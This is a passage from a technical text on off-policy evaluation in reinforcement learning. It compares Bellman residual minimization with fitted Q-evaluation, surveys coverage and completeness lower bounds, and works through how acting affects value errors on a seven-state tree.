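Fujimoto and colleagues used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. In each, the policy moves a robot by setting the forces at its joints, each a number between −1 and 1. The target policy was a deterministic expert trained for three million steps with TD3, a standard algorithm. The behaviour policy was a noisy copy of the expert. At noise level $n$, it took a uniformly random action with probability $n$ and otherwise added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $n$ to the expert's action. Noise levels ranged from 0, which gives on-policy data, to 0.5.

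They compared two ways of learning the expert's values. Bellman residual minimization (BRM) reduces the squared TD error by changing both the estimate and its target, as Baird's residual algorithms do. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), the fitted-Q algorithm for a fixed policy, changes only the estimate. It takes its targets from a target network, which here followed the main network slowly. Otherwise the two methods used the same network and settings.

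A simulator lets experimenters measure value error directly. They put the robot back into a recorded state, made it take the recorded action, ran the expert for 1,000 steps and added up the discounted rewards to get the true value. The simulator and the expert are both deterministic, so the TD error equals the Bellman error and random transitions cannot explain the results. The table shows the mean squared Bellman error and the value error for HalfCheetah. Value error is the mean absolute error divided by the average true value, so 0.50 means that estimates are off by half the average true value.

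| Noise in the data | BRM Bellman error | BRM value error | FQE Bellman error | FQE value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (on-policy) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2,442 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 244 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |

BRM's Bellman error was ten times lower on the noisiest data than on on-policy data, but its value error rose from 0.03 to 0.50. At noise 0.5, FQE's Bellman error was 1,600 times BRM's, but its value error was half as large. FQE had the lower value error on all 25 noisy datasets across the five tasks. The gap was widest on Humanoid, where FQE's value error was 0.10 and BRM's was 0.63 at noise 0.5.

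The average true value on HalfCheetah is about 1,382, so BRM's value error of 0.50 is roughly 690 units of reward. Its mean squared Bellman error of 0.09 corresponds to a typical error of 0.3. By the second identity, if Bellman errors were that small along the expert's whole path, the value error could not exceed $0.3/(1-0.99) = 30$. For an error of 690 units, the average Bellman error along that path must be at least 6.9, and most of it must lie at state-action pairs outside the data.

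BRM's estimates were usually closer to the value of the noisy behaviour policy than to the expert's, and were often pulled toward zero. Fujimoto and colleagues also used BRM to evaluate a weaker policy, trained with TD3 for only 300,000 steps. On the noisiest datasets, BRM gave this policy the same value as the expert, so the estimate hardly depended on which policy BRM was evaluating.

### Why fixed targets help, and when they don't

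A small example shows the difference between the methods. A stored pair gives reward 0 and leads to a pair missing from the data. The missing pair is worth 8 and the discount is 0.9, so the stored pair is worth 7.2. The current estimate is correct for the missing pair but is 10 for the stored pair.

FQE computes the target $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ and lowers the stored pair's estimate to that value, which is correct. BRM can also reduce the TD error by raising the estimate for the missing pair. If each pair has its own table entry, gradient descent stops at about 8.45 for the stored pair and 9.39 for the missing one. The TD error is then zero, but the stored pair's estimate is still wrong, and the missing pair's estimate is no longer at its correct value of 8.

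FQE does well here only because the missing pair already had a good estimate. If that estimate had been 12, FQE would have moved the stored pair from 10 to 10.8, further from its true value. Fujimoto and colleagues give a general condition: an exact round of FQE reduces the largest value error on the data if $\gamma$ times the largest error in the expected next values is smaller than the current largest error on the data. The condition fails with an estimate of 12, because the next value is off by 4 and $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ exceeds the stored pair's current error of 2.8.

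No recorded reward directly corrects the estimate for the missing pair, so it has to come from generalisation across similar actions, which can work surprisingly well. The added noise was meant to make every recorded action differ from the expert's, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite even at noise 0.1. Yet FQE's value error on Humanoid at that level was only 0.03. The coefficient is too pessimistic for these robots because it ignores data from nearby actions.

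But FQE needs to generalise well during training, because each round's targets depend on the network's earlier predictions, unlike the labels in ordinary supervised learning. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this makes FQE especially sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Some of their FQE runs on HalfCheetah diverged at noise 0.1 and 0.2, and they left those runs out of the averages, so FQE looks better in these two rows of the table than it was. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, also found that FQE often diverged when evaluating policies from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets.

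FQE's advantage can disappear when the data cover very few state-action pairs. Rawat compared FQE and BRM in a model of economic growth, where the action is how much capital to hold next period. The dataset had 2,000 transitions from the optimal policy, but they covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible state-action pairs. BRM's Bellman error was about 1,500 times lower than FQE's, but the average value errors were 7.38 and 7.31, well within the variation between runs. The greedy policies from both methods chose the optimal action in only 6 to 8 percent of states. Unlike in the robot experiment, the methods learned optimal values, and the value error was averaged over all pairs, nearly all of them unseen. FQE could still have been more accurate on the 11 observed pairs, but that would be of little use to an agent choosing among the others.

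### Low training loss is not evidence of accuracy

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether Bellman error can rank value functions when no transitions are missing. They trained on one complete on-policy trajectory of 1,000 transitions and included Monte Carlo estimation, which is not designed to reduce Bellman error. The results for HalfCheetah, now as average absolute errors in reward units, were as follows.

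| Method | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| BRM | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| FQE | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The ranking by Bellman error is the reverse of the ranking by value error. The data contain every relevant transition, so cancellation must be responsible. BRM's value errors came in long runs of the same sign, so consecutive errors almost cancelled in the Bellman error.

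Bellman error is more informative when one method produced all the value functions and the test data are on-policy. Under those conditions, the correlation between Bellman error and value error among BRM's value functions was between 0.74 and 0.99, depending on the task. On test data with noise 0.1, the correlation was negative on all five tasks, from −0.46 to −0.83, so BRM functions with lower Bellman error usually had higher value error. FQE's own training loss was no better a guide than Bellman error. The loss gives FQE a useful target for the next update, but a low final loss doesn't show that the targets were right.

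Practitioners therefore can't use training loss to tell whether a value function is accurate or which of two is better. Testing on held-out transitions from the same behaviour policy doesn't help, because those transitions have the same gaps. If practitioners can run the target policy, the simplest check is to compare predicted values with observed returns. In offline reinforcement learning they can't do this, but they still have to choose between value functions trained with different network sizes and learning rates.

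### Choosing between value functions offline

Random transitions make this choice harder even with full coverage. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, each of which pays its value as a final reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first state is worth 4.5. A candidate that values the three states at 4.5, 8 and 2 is wrong about the last two. But if the data contain equally many first and second steps, its mean squared TD error is about 5.6, compared with 10.1 for the correct values. The correct values have a higher error because the squared TD error includes the variance of the target, as it does in residual algorithms.

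Newer selection methods multiply each TD error by a weight that depends on the state and action, instead of squaring it, and then average the results so that the random parts cancel. A correct value function gives an average of zero for every choice of weights. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) uses such weighted averages to train a value function. The hard part is finding weights that expose a wrong candidate's errors. Liu and colleagues use the candidate value functions as weights and pick the candidate whose worst average is smallest. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) uses the differences between candidates. If one candidate is correct, the difference between it and a wrong candidate equals the wrong one's value error. The method also subtracts a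 penalty so that a very bad candidate cannot distort the comparison between good ones.

On a Hopper benchmark with 15 candidate value functions per case, the functions chosen by van der Laan and colleagues' method mispredicted the policy's return by 1.78 on average, compared with 6.75 for those chosen by squared TD error. On the benchmark's poor-coverage cases, the errors were 5.26 and 12.02, so their method was still better but much less accurate. Liu and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy when they gradually replaced data from the target policy with data from a very different one.

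The guarantees for these selectors also contain coverage conditions. The one for the difference method requires that any value error make its own weighted average of TD errors nonzero, which always holds for on-policy data but can fail under distribution shift. A version that reweights the data to match the target policy's occupancy removes this requirement, but it works only if the data include everything the policy visits. On the poor-coverage Hopper cases, reweighting changed the error only from 5.26 to 5.25. In the two-state process with no records of B, every realizable candidate has zero TD error on every record, so all the weighted averages are zero whatever the weights, and no selector of this kind can distinguish the candidates.

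### Bellman calibration

Another approach is to correct a value function after training. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) starts from a weaker requirement than the Bellman equation. A value function is Bellman calibrated if, in every group of states with the same predicted value, the bootstrapped targets under the target policy average to that value. If states with a prediction of 50 have targets that average 40, the method lowers that prediction without retraining the network. This also changes other states' targets, so the method repeats the correction several times.

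The true value function is always calibrated, but a calibrated function can still be wrong because errors can cancel among states with the same prediction. van der Laan and Kallus bound the value error by the calibration error plus the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the predictions, with the sum multiplied by a coverage factor and by $1/(1-\gamma)$. If a network predicts 50 for two states worth 20 and 80, no relabelling can separate them.

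Calibration therefore helps most when predictions rank states well but have the wrong scale. In a simulation where rewards had changed since training, calibrating on a small recent sample cut the mean squared value error by about 37 percent. The gain was much smaller for a reasonably well-trained FQE network on Hopper. Calibration error fell by about 23 percent, but the mean squared Bellman error did not improve and the error in the predicted return fell by only about 2 percent.

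Missing data also limit this method. The coverage factor is infinite if the policy leads to states that are missing from the data. In the two-state process, any estimate with $V(A) = 0.9\,V(B)$ is perfectly calibrated on the records of A. Where coverage is thin, van der Laan and Kallus suggest calibrating Q on the recorded state-action pairs, which avoids unstable importance weights. The guarantee then applies only to those pairs, and the targets for those pairs still include the network's values for the target policy's next actions, even when the data don't contain those actions.

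## Constructed problems that show how much coverage is enough

On the simulated robots, fitted Q-evaluation was often accurate even though the concentrability coefficient was infinite, but confirming this required the simulator. Someone without a simulator needs a guarantee that the data were sufficient. The known guarantees combine an assumption about what the learner can represent with an assumption about coverage. To find out how far each assumption can be weakened, theorists construct problems where a weaker version holds and the learner still fails.

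### Bellman completeness and the fitted-Q guarantee

In round $k$, the fitted-Q algorithm runs a regression whose correct answer is the Bellman update of the previous estimate:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f_{k-1})(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f_{k-1}(s',\pi)].$$

If the learner cannot represent $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for its current estimate $f$, some error remains even with unlimited data, and the next round builds on that error. The estimates depend on the data, so nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Bellman completeness therefore requires the function class $\mathcal{F}$ to contain $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$.

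As Jiang and Xie point out, a larger class may violate this requirement more than a smaller one, whereas in ordinary regression a larger class can only improve the best available fit. A class that contains only $Q^\pi$ is complete, because the update leaves $Q^\pi$ unchanged. If one wrong function $f$ is added, the class must also contain $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, the update of $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, and so on.

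With completeness, the guarantee takes three steps. The first is ordinary statistics. Each regression has a root-mean-square error on the data distribution of about

$$\epsilon \approx V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $|\mathcal{F}|$ the number of candidate functions, $n$ the number of transitions and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure.

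The second step follows these errors along the target policy's path. After $K$ rounds starting from $f_0 = 0$, the estimate approximates the return over $K$ steps. The error in the predicted $K$-step return is exactly

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{d_t^\pi}\big[f_{K-t} - \mathcal{T}^\pi f_{K-t-1}\big],$$

where $d_t^\pi$ is the distribution of state-action pairs that the policy reaches at step $t$. This is the identity for Bellman errors from earlier, with each round's regression error in place of a single function's Bellman error.

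The third step moves from the data to the policy's path, using the concentrability coefficient as before. If $C$ bounds the coefficient at every step, the root-mean-square regression error grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{C}$. Adding up the steps gives

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\sqrt{C}\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K V_{\max}.$$

The last term covers the rewards after step $K$. With a discount of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, $C = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, values can be as high as 10. The first term is then 1, and the second falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds.

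This bound does not depend on the number of states, and it grows only polynomially with the horizon. Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of transitions needed for the same absolute error by 10,000, because $V_{\max}$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ each grow tenfold and the number of transitions scales with the square of their product.

Importance sampling needs no function class, and it works even when the learner cannot observe the full state. In Jiang and Xie's bound, the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to $C_\mathcal{A}^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C_\mathcal{A}$ is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability for an action to the behaviour policy's. If that ratio is 1.1, $C_\mathcal{A}^H$ is about 7 for 20 steps and almost 14,000 for 100. It stays moderate only if the policies become more alike as episodes get longer. The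 concentrability coefficient can be much smaller than $C_\mathcal{A}^H$. It is 2 in the earlier one-state example, where importance sampling could use only one episode in a million.

### Even feature coverage with an exponential cost

Completeness is a strong assumption, and ordinary linear regression needs only realizability and feature coverage. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, asked whether these two conditions are also enough for evaluating a policy. They studied the most favourable form of both conditions, in which the values of every policy are linear and the data cover all $d$ feature directions equally. Even then, any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ transitions in the worst case, where $H$ is the number of steps.

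When $d = 8$ and $H = 10$, the process has ten levels, each with four ordinary states and one hub, for a total of 50 states, and there is no discounting. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next level's hub, and action 2 leads to the next level's ordinary state with the same number. From a hub, both actions lead to the next hub. The data contain both actions from every ordinary state, equally often, and no actions from hubs. The policy starts in the first hub, so it visits only hubs.

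The feature vector for action 1 in ordinary state $i$ is the unit vector $e_i$, and for action 2 it is $e_{i+4}$. The hub's vector is $\tfrac12(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4)$, which also has length 1. Any linear value function must therefore assign a hub half the sum of the four action-1 values on its level. When those four values are equal, the hub's value is twice each of them.

Ordinary states give no reward until the last level, where the reward is $+1$ or $-1$ with a small mean $r_0$. Wang and colleagues choose the hubs' rewards so that the linear relation holds for the true values of every policy.

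| Level | Action 1 in an ordinary state | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $r_0$ | $2r_0$ |
| 9 | $2r_0$ | $4r_0$ |
| 8 | $4r_0$ | $8r_0$ |
| 1 | $512r_0$ | $1{,}024r_0$ |

Suppose a learner overestimates all the ordinary values on level 10 by 0.001. It has no records of the hub there, so it uses the linear relation and overestimates the hub by 0.002. On level 9, action 1 gives no reward and leads to that hub, so all four action-1 values are too high by 0.002, and the level-9 hub is too high by 0.004. The error doubles at each level and reaches about 1.02 at the first hub.

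A better algorithm cannot avoid this problem. The first hub is worth 0 if $r_0 = 0$ and 1 if $r_0 = 1/1{,}024$. All recorded transitions, and all recorded rewards before level 10, follow the same rules in both processes. The data differ only in the last-level rewards, which are $+1$ with probability 50 percent in the first process and about 50.05 percent in the second. Detecting this difference takes on the order of $1{,}024^2$ records, or about a million. With 20 levels, it takes about a trillion. Choosing a policy is just as hard if the agent can either take a fixed reward of 0.5 or enter the process.

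A single record of the first hub would distinguish the two processes, since its reward is 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. As in the two-state process with no records of B, feature coverage does not make up for the missing states.

Completeness fails here too. Suppose the current estimate for the next hub is $x$. The Bellman update gives $x$ for action 1 in each ordinary state, and $x$ plus the hub's reward for the hub on the same level. But a linear function that gives $x$ for those ordinary states must give $2x$ for the hub. The two hub values agree only if $x$ equals the hub's reward, which holds only for the correct value.

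Wang and colleagues also prove that linear evaluation is feasible without completeness if the distribution shift is small enough. Their bound on the squared error contains one factor per level for the mismatch between the features in the data and those the policy leads to. Over 20 levels, factors of 1.05 multiply to about 2.7 and factors of 2 to about a million.

### What linear evaluation needs the data to cover

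If covering every feature direction is not enough and covering every state is too much to ask, the right requirement must lie somewhere else. Amortila, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive one for least-squares TD, assuming only that the target policy's values are linear in the features. The method solves $A\theta = b$, where $b$ is the average of $\phi r$ and

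$$A = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\phi\,(\phi - \gamma\phi')^\top\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature vector of a recorded pair and $\phi'$ that of the next pair under the target policy. Their coverage measure, called feature-dynamics coverage, is

$$C_\phi = (1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\phi_0,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector at the start and $\Sigma$ the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. For large $n$, the error in the predicted return is at most of the order of $\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\phi\log(1/\delta)/n}$.

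The coverage measure $C_\phi$ separates the hopeless two-state example from the unstable one. With features 0.9 and 1 and data from the first state alone, the matrix $A$ is 0 and $C_\phi$ is infinite. With features 1 and 2, $A = -0.8$, and $C_\phi = 0.01/0.64$, or about 0.016, for an agent that starts in state 1. This small value is consistent with least-squares TD succeeding there.

Suppose we fit the best linear rule for predicting the next feature vector from the current one, and apply it repeatedly starting from $\phi_0$. $C_\phi$ also measures how well the data cover the discounted sum of these predicted vectors, as long as that sum converges. In the hub process, the fitted rule correctly predicts the hub's vector after action 1 in any ordinary state. The hub's own vector is half the sum of four ordinary vectors, so from the hub the rule predicts twice the hub's vector. The real agent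 moves from hub to hub and its feature vector never changes, but the predicted vector doubles at each level. This doubling is the error amplification that Wang and colleagues found.

Under completeness, the fitted rule predicts the average next features exactly, and the measure reduces to the standard one for linear problems, which depends only on how well the data cover the policy's average feature vector. With a table, the measure becomes the average of the squared visit ratio over the data, which is never more than the concentrability coefficient. For the dataset with 90 percent left and 10 percent right, the policy that chooses at random has a largest ratio of 5 but an average squared ratio of 2.8. Amortila and colleagues contrast this measure with an older candidate, the reciprocal of the smallest singular value of $A$, which changes under a mere rescaling of the features.

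### Data from states that no policy reaches

Realizability is not sufficient even when the concentrability coefficient is finite. The hub process does not show this, because its coefficient is infinite, but Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their construction, the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy and the learner has to choose between only two candidate value functions, yet any algorithm needs on the order of $S^{1/3}$ transitions in a process with $S$ states.

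The agent makes one decision, at the start. Action 1 leads to state W, which gives a known reward forever. Action 2 leads at random to one of the intermediate states that Foster and colleagues call planted. A planted state leads to X, which gives a reward of 1 forever, or to Y, which gives no reward. The other intermediate states are unplanted and lead to Z or Y, but no policy can reach them. The learner doesn't know which states are planted or which of two kinds of process it faces.

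| | Half planted | Quarter planted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 (discount 0.9) | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Value of action 2 (discount 0.9) | 2.03 | 4.05 |

The right choice at the start depends on how often planted states lead to X, but the data contain all intermediate states equally often, planted or not. One in eight records from these states goes to X in both the half-planted process ($1/2 \times 1/4$) and the quarter-planted one ($1/4 \times 1/2$), and three in eight go to Z in both. Z's reward would reveal the right choice, but the data contain no records from Z. The coefficient doesn't require any, because no policy reaches Z.

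Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. If someone deleted the records from unplanted states, the share of the remaining records that go to X would be 1/4 or 1/2, and a few dozen records would be enough to tell which. The learner can't delete them because it doesn't know which states are planted. Records of action 2 at the start end in planted states, but such a record helps only if another record begins in the same state. With many states, that rarely happens until the number of records approaches $\sqrt{S}$. An agent that could act would only need to take action 2 a few dozen times.

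The lower bound grows only as the cube root of the number of states $S$, so in a process with a trillion states the proof rules out success only for datasets of fewer than 500 transitions. But $S$ can grow without limit while the coefficient, the discount and the number of candidate functions stay fixed, so those quantities alone cannot bound the number of transitions needed.

Two functions are enough for realizability because each candidate function gives all intermediate states the same value. Completeness requires far more functions. Suppose the Bellman update of a quarter-planted process is applied to the half-planted value function, in which Z gives a reward of 1/3 per step. At a discount of 0.9, planted states get 4.5 and unplanted states get 1.5. The result is different for every planted set, so a complete class needs a separate function for each one. With 25 planted states out of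 100, there are about $2.4\times10^{23}$ possible sets. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of states, so the fitted-Q guarantee no longer helps.

The argument depends on random transitions. If every transition is deterministic, concentrability and realizability are enough, because the squared TD error then equals the squared Bellman error and a learner can minimize it directly. A stronger coverage condition would also avoid the problem. It requires the data to include every state that any recorded transition could lead to, in proportion to its probability, so the dataset would have to contain records of Z.

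Real data come from running policies, which cannot visit unreachable states, so Foster and colleagues built a second process in which every state is reachable. Its unplanted states lead to the planted states of a further layer, and so on through many layers. The chance of reaching Z halves with each layer, so Z is almost certainly missing from the data. The number of transitions needed grows either almost as fast as $S^{1/3}$ or exponentially in the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon.

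Both results assume that the learner receives transitions one at a time, without knowing which belong to the same episode. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists two 2024 results for learners that receive whole trajectories instead. The first, by Tkachuk and colleagues, is that whole trajectories are enough for linear value functions if the class contains every policy's values and the data cover every policy. The second, by Jia and colleagues, is a negative result for the case where both conditions hold for only one policy.

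### Covering every policy or only the best one

Evaluating a given policy requires coverage of that policy. Learning a policy requires more, and an inequality in Jiang and Xie's article shows where the extra requirement comes from. Let $f$ be an estimate of $Q^*$, $\pi_f$ its greedy policy and $\mathcal{T}$ the Bellman update with the maximum. The return lost by following $\pi_f$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathcal{T}f - f] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}[f - \mathcal{T}f]\Big).$$

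The two terms concern estimates that are too low along the best policy's path and estimates that are too high along the learned policy's path. Nobody knows the learned policy before training, so a general guarantee for fitted Q-iteration (the fitted-Q algorithm with the maximum) needs data that cover every policy it might produce.

Covering every policy with a small coefficient can be impossible. In a tree with two actions and 20 levels, each of the million or so paths belongs to a different policy, so for any dataset, at least one policy has a coefficient of a million or more. Coverage is easier in environments with more structure. If the transition probabilities depend linearly on $d$ features, some data distribution covers every policy with a coefficient of at most $d$ times the number of actions.

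Pessimistic algorithms lower uncertain estimates to limit the overestimation term, so the data need to cover only one good policy. Jiang and Xie prove that this coverage is enough when the function class contains the value function of every candidate policy and is complete for the policy one wants to match. But many practical methods represent only $Q^*$, and for these, whether the coverage is enough depends on the function class.

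Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient algorithm that matches the performance of any policy the data cover well, if the value functions form a linear class that is complete under the Bellman update with the maximum over actions. If completeness holds only up to an error $\varepsilon$, the loss grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. An error of 0.0001 can therefore produce a loss of around 0.01, ignoring other factors. If the data cover everything, or the agent can collect its own, the loss grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

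The reason is that choosing the best action can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Suppose two actions have features $(1, 1+\varepsilon/2)$ and $(-1, 1-\varepsilon/2)$. The data show that the reward weight on the second feature is 1, but the weight on the first could be 1 or $-1$. An agent that uses only the known weight takes the first action to gain $\varepsilon$, and earns about 2 or about 0. Choosing at random earns an average of 1 in either case. Randomizing between nearly tied actions is therefore safer, but it loses reward when the better action really is better, and the best compromise loses about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Golowich and Moitra's lower bound uses a comparison policy that is not optimal. They leave open whether the square root is also unavoidable when the comparison policy is optimal.

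Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that, for general function classes, realizability of $Q^*$, completeness and coverage of the best policy are together not enough for any algorithm to succeed. Their proof uses a class of only four functions.

At the start, one of the actions $u$ and $v$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ and the other with probability $1/2+\Delta$, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The action with the higher probability leads to a random state in group B, and the other leads to a random state in group A. All states in group B lead to one final state, where action $z$ gives a reward of 1. All states in group A lead to another final state, where $z$ gives 0, one of the actions $x$ and $y$ gives 1, and the other gives $-2$. The data contain only $z$ at the final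 states.

Under optimal play, both groups are worth 1, so $Q^*$ does not show which group a state belongs to. But in group A the agent can earn that 1 only by guessing between $x$ and $y$. The safe plan is to reach group B and take $z$, which requires learning which first action leads there. The learner can do this from the difference in reward, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records, or by matching intermediate states across records, which takes about $\sqrt{S}$. Until then, picking a first action at random and then taking $z$ loses about half a unit of reward, however small $\Delta$ is. Usually an agent that cannot distinguish two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ loses only $\Delta$. A related construction shows that the difficulty remains even when the data contain whole trajectories.

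The table below compares these results. "Enough" means that the number of transitions needed grows only polynomially with quantities such as the horizon, the coverage coefficient and the logarithm of the class size.

| What the function class satisfies | What the data cover | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, contains every policy's values | Every feature direction | No (Wang and colleagues) |
| Contains every policy's values | Every policy | No, with separate transitions (Foster and colleagues) |
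| Bellman complete | Every policy | Yes (Jiang and Xie) |
| Contains every policy's values, complete for one policy | That policy | Yes (Jiang and Xie) |
| Linear and Bellman complete | One policy | Yes (Golowich and Moitra) |
| Contains $Q^*$, Bellman complete | The best policy | No (Liu and colleagues) |

Each "no" applies to every algorithm, even one with unlimited computing time, because the data do not distinguish the possible processes well enough. It describes the worst case, so many problems with the same properties may still be easy. Two other limits apply only to particular methods. The divergence in the Tsitsiklis-Van Roy example affects TD and fitted-Q but not least-squares TD, and the exponential data requirement in the one-state example affects importance sampling but not methods that use the state.

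Liu and colleagues attribute their negative result to the difference between knowing values and knowing what to do. Suppose the data leave two candidates for $Q^*$. In one, action $x$ is worth 1 and $y$ is worth 0. In the other, these values are swapped. Action $z$ is worth 0.99 in both. An agent that commits to either candidate risks losing 1, while choosing $z$ loses only 0.01 either way. Their algorithm looks for compromises like $z$, and its bound on the loss has one part for estimation error and another for the difficulty of deciding among the remaining candidates.

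The second part stays small if the best action in every state beats the second-best by a clear margin, which a small $\Delta$ rules out in the construction. It also stays small if the objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy, because small changes in the values then cause only small changes in the policy. With such a penalty, the number of transitions needed for a loss of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where the loss includes the penalty. An earlier analysis, which measured the loss without the penalty, gave $1/\epsilon^4$.

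## Learning from self-generated data: a seven-state tree and paired Atari agents

Some of the negative results for fixed datasets disappear once the learner can act. In Foster and colleagues' process with planted states, the learner can find the second action's value by taking it a few dozen times. But the agent's values also determine which actions it takes, and those actions determine the data it learns its next values from, so acting creates a loop that can either remove errors or preserve them.

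### Overrated and underrated actions

The loop is easiest to follow in a bandit, a problem in which each episode consists of one action and its reward. Suppose action X always gives a reward of 5 and action Y always gives 8. An agent that estimates X at 9 and Y at 7 takes X, receives 5 and lowers its estimate for X to 5. It then takes Y and learns that Y gives 8, so its overestimate of X misled it for only one episode. An agent that starts with estimates of 6 for X and 4 for Y also takes X and lowers that estimate to 5, but it keeps taking X because 5 is still more than 4. Only exploration can correct its estimate for Y. If the agent acts at random in 2 percent of episodes, it tries Y about once in 100 episodes.

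*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term corrective feedback for the way acting corrects overestimated action values. An agent that prefers actions with high estimates tries the actions it overrates, and so collects the data that show those estimates are too high.

Corrective feedback also makes it hard to judge from a log which data were useful. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers a learner that pulls the worse arm of a two-armed bandit and gets a reward of zero. Someone who retrains on the same log with less weight on that event may find that the final policy improves, and conclude that the event did harm. But if the learner had given the event less weight at the time, it would have switched to the better arm more slowly and ended up worse. The paper proves that these two ways of calculating the event's effect can give opposite signs after only two rounds.

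### Q-learning on a seven-state tree

In a bandit, the observed reward is what the action is worth. With bootstrapping, the label for an action contains another estimate, so trying an overrated action doesn't necessarily reveal that it is overrated. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-state tree that has a root, two middle states and four leaves. The agent chooses between two actions at each state. Above the leaves, these actions lead to the left or right child. Rewards come only at the leaves, where the episode ends.

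Every episode passes through the root, one middle state and one leaf, so an agent that acts at random updates the root four times as often as any given leaf. But only the leaves have real rewards as their targets. The targets for the other states are estimates from the level below, so their values ultimately depend on the leaves, which the agent updates least often.

With a table, this only causes a delay, but it does more damage when states share parameters. Kumar and colleagues draw some states as circles and others as boxes, and updating the estimate at one circle changes the estimates at all circles.

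Suppose the discount is 0.9, one leaf on the left gives a reward of 1, one on the right gives 0.5, and the other two give nothing. The true values are then 0.9 for the left middle state, 0.45 for the right one and 0.81 for the root. The root and the leaf with reward 0.5 share parameters so that a change of 1 in either estimate changes the other by 0.8, though the learner can still represent all the true values. All estimates start out correct except the root's, which starts at 0, and each visit sets a state's estimate equal to its target. The agent moves to the next state with the higher estimate, except at the root in episode 2, where it goes right at random.

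| After episode | Route | Root | Right middle state | Right leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.81 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 2 | Right (random) | 0.29 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Right | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Right | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Left | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| True value | | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In episode 1, the agent corrects its estimate for the root, which spoils its estimate for a leaf it has not visited. In episode 2, the right middle state takes its target from that leaf, and its estimate rises to 1.03, above the 0.9 on the left. The agent then visits the leaf and corrects its estimate, but only after the middle state has already been updated. In the next two episodes, the agent chooses to go right. Each time, it corrects the leaf's estimate at the end of the episode, and the root update at the start of the next episode raises it again.

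The order of the updates matters a lot here. If the learner had updated the leaf before the middle state in episode 2, the middle state would have received its correct value of 0.45, and the agent would have gone left from then on. Kumar and colleagues show the same effect on their tree, where updating level by level from the leaves upward uses very few wrong targets and takes only a few rounds.

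In this small example the agent recovers after two bad episodes, but in a deeper tree it has fewer chances to recover. With ten decisions before the leaves, an agent that acts at random reaches a given leaf once in 1,024 episodes on average, but it updates the root every episode.

### Failure with every transition in the data

Kumar and colleagues ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause by giving the learner every transition of several small environments. The current policy determined only how much weight each transition received in training. The value function was a neural network with two hidden layers. Because the environments were small enough to compute the true optimal values, they could track the value error, averaged over the state-action pairs that the current policy visits.

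When the weights followed the current policy, the value error fell quickly at first and then stayed well above zero. When they followed the mixture of all past policies, as in a replay buffer (a store of past transitions), the learner got stuck less often. However, its error jumped repeatedly, sometimes when the policy was already close to optimal, and it learned very little on a task with sparse rewards.

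Kumar and colleagues also checked whether visits reduce error. In a bandit, where the labels are true values, error fell most at the pairs the policy visited most, until learning was complete after about 25 rounds. With bootstrapped labels, frequent visits went together with growing error for long periods.

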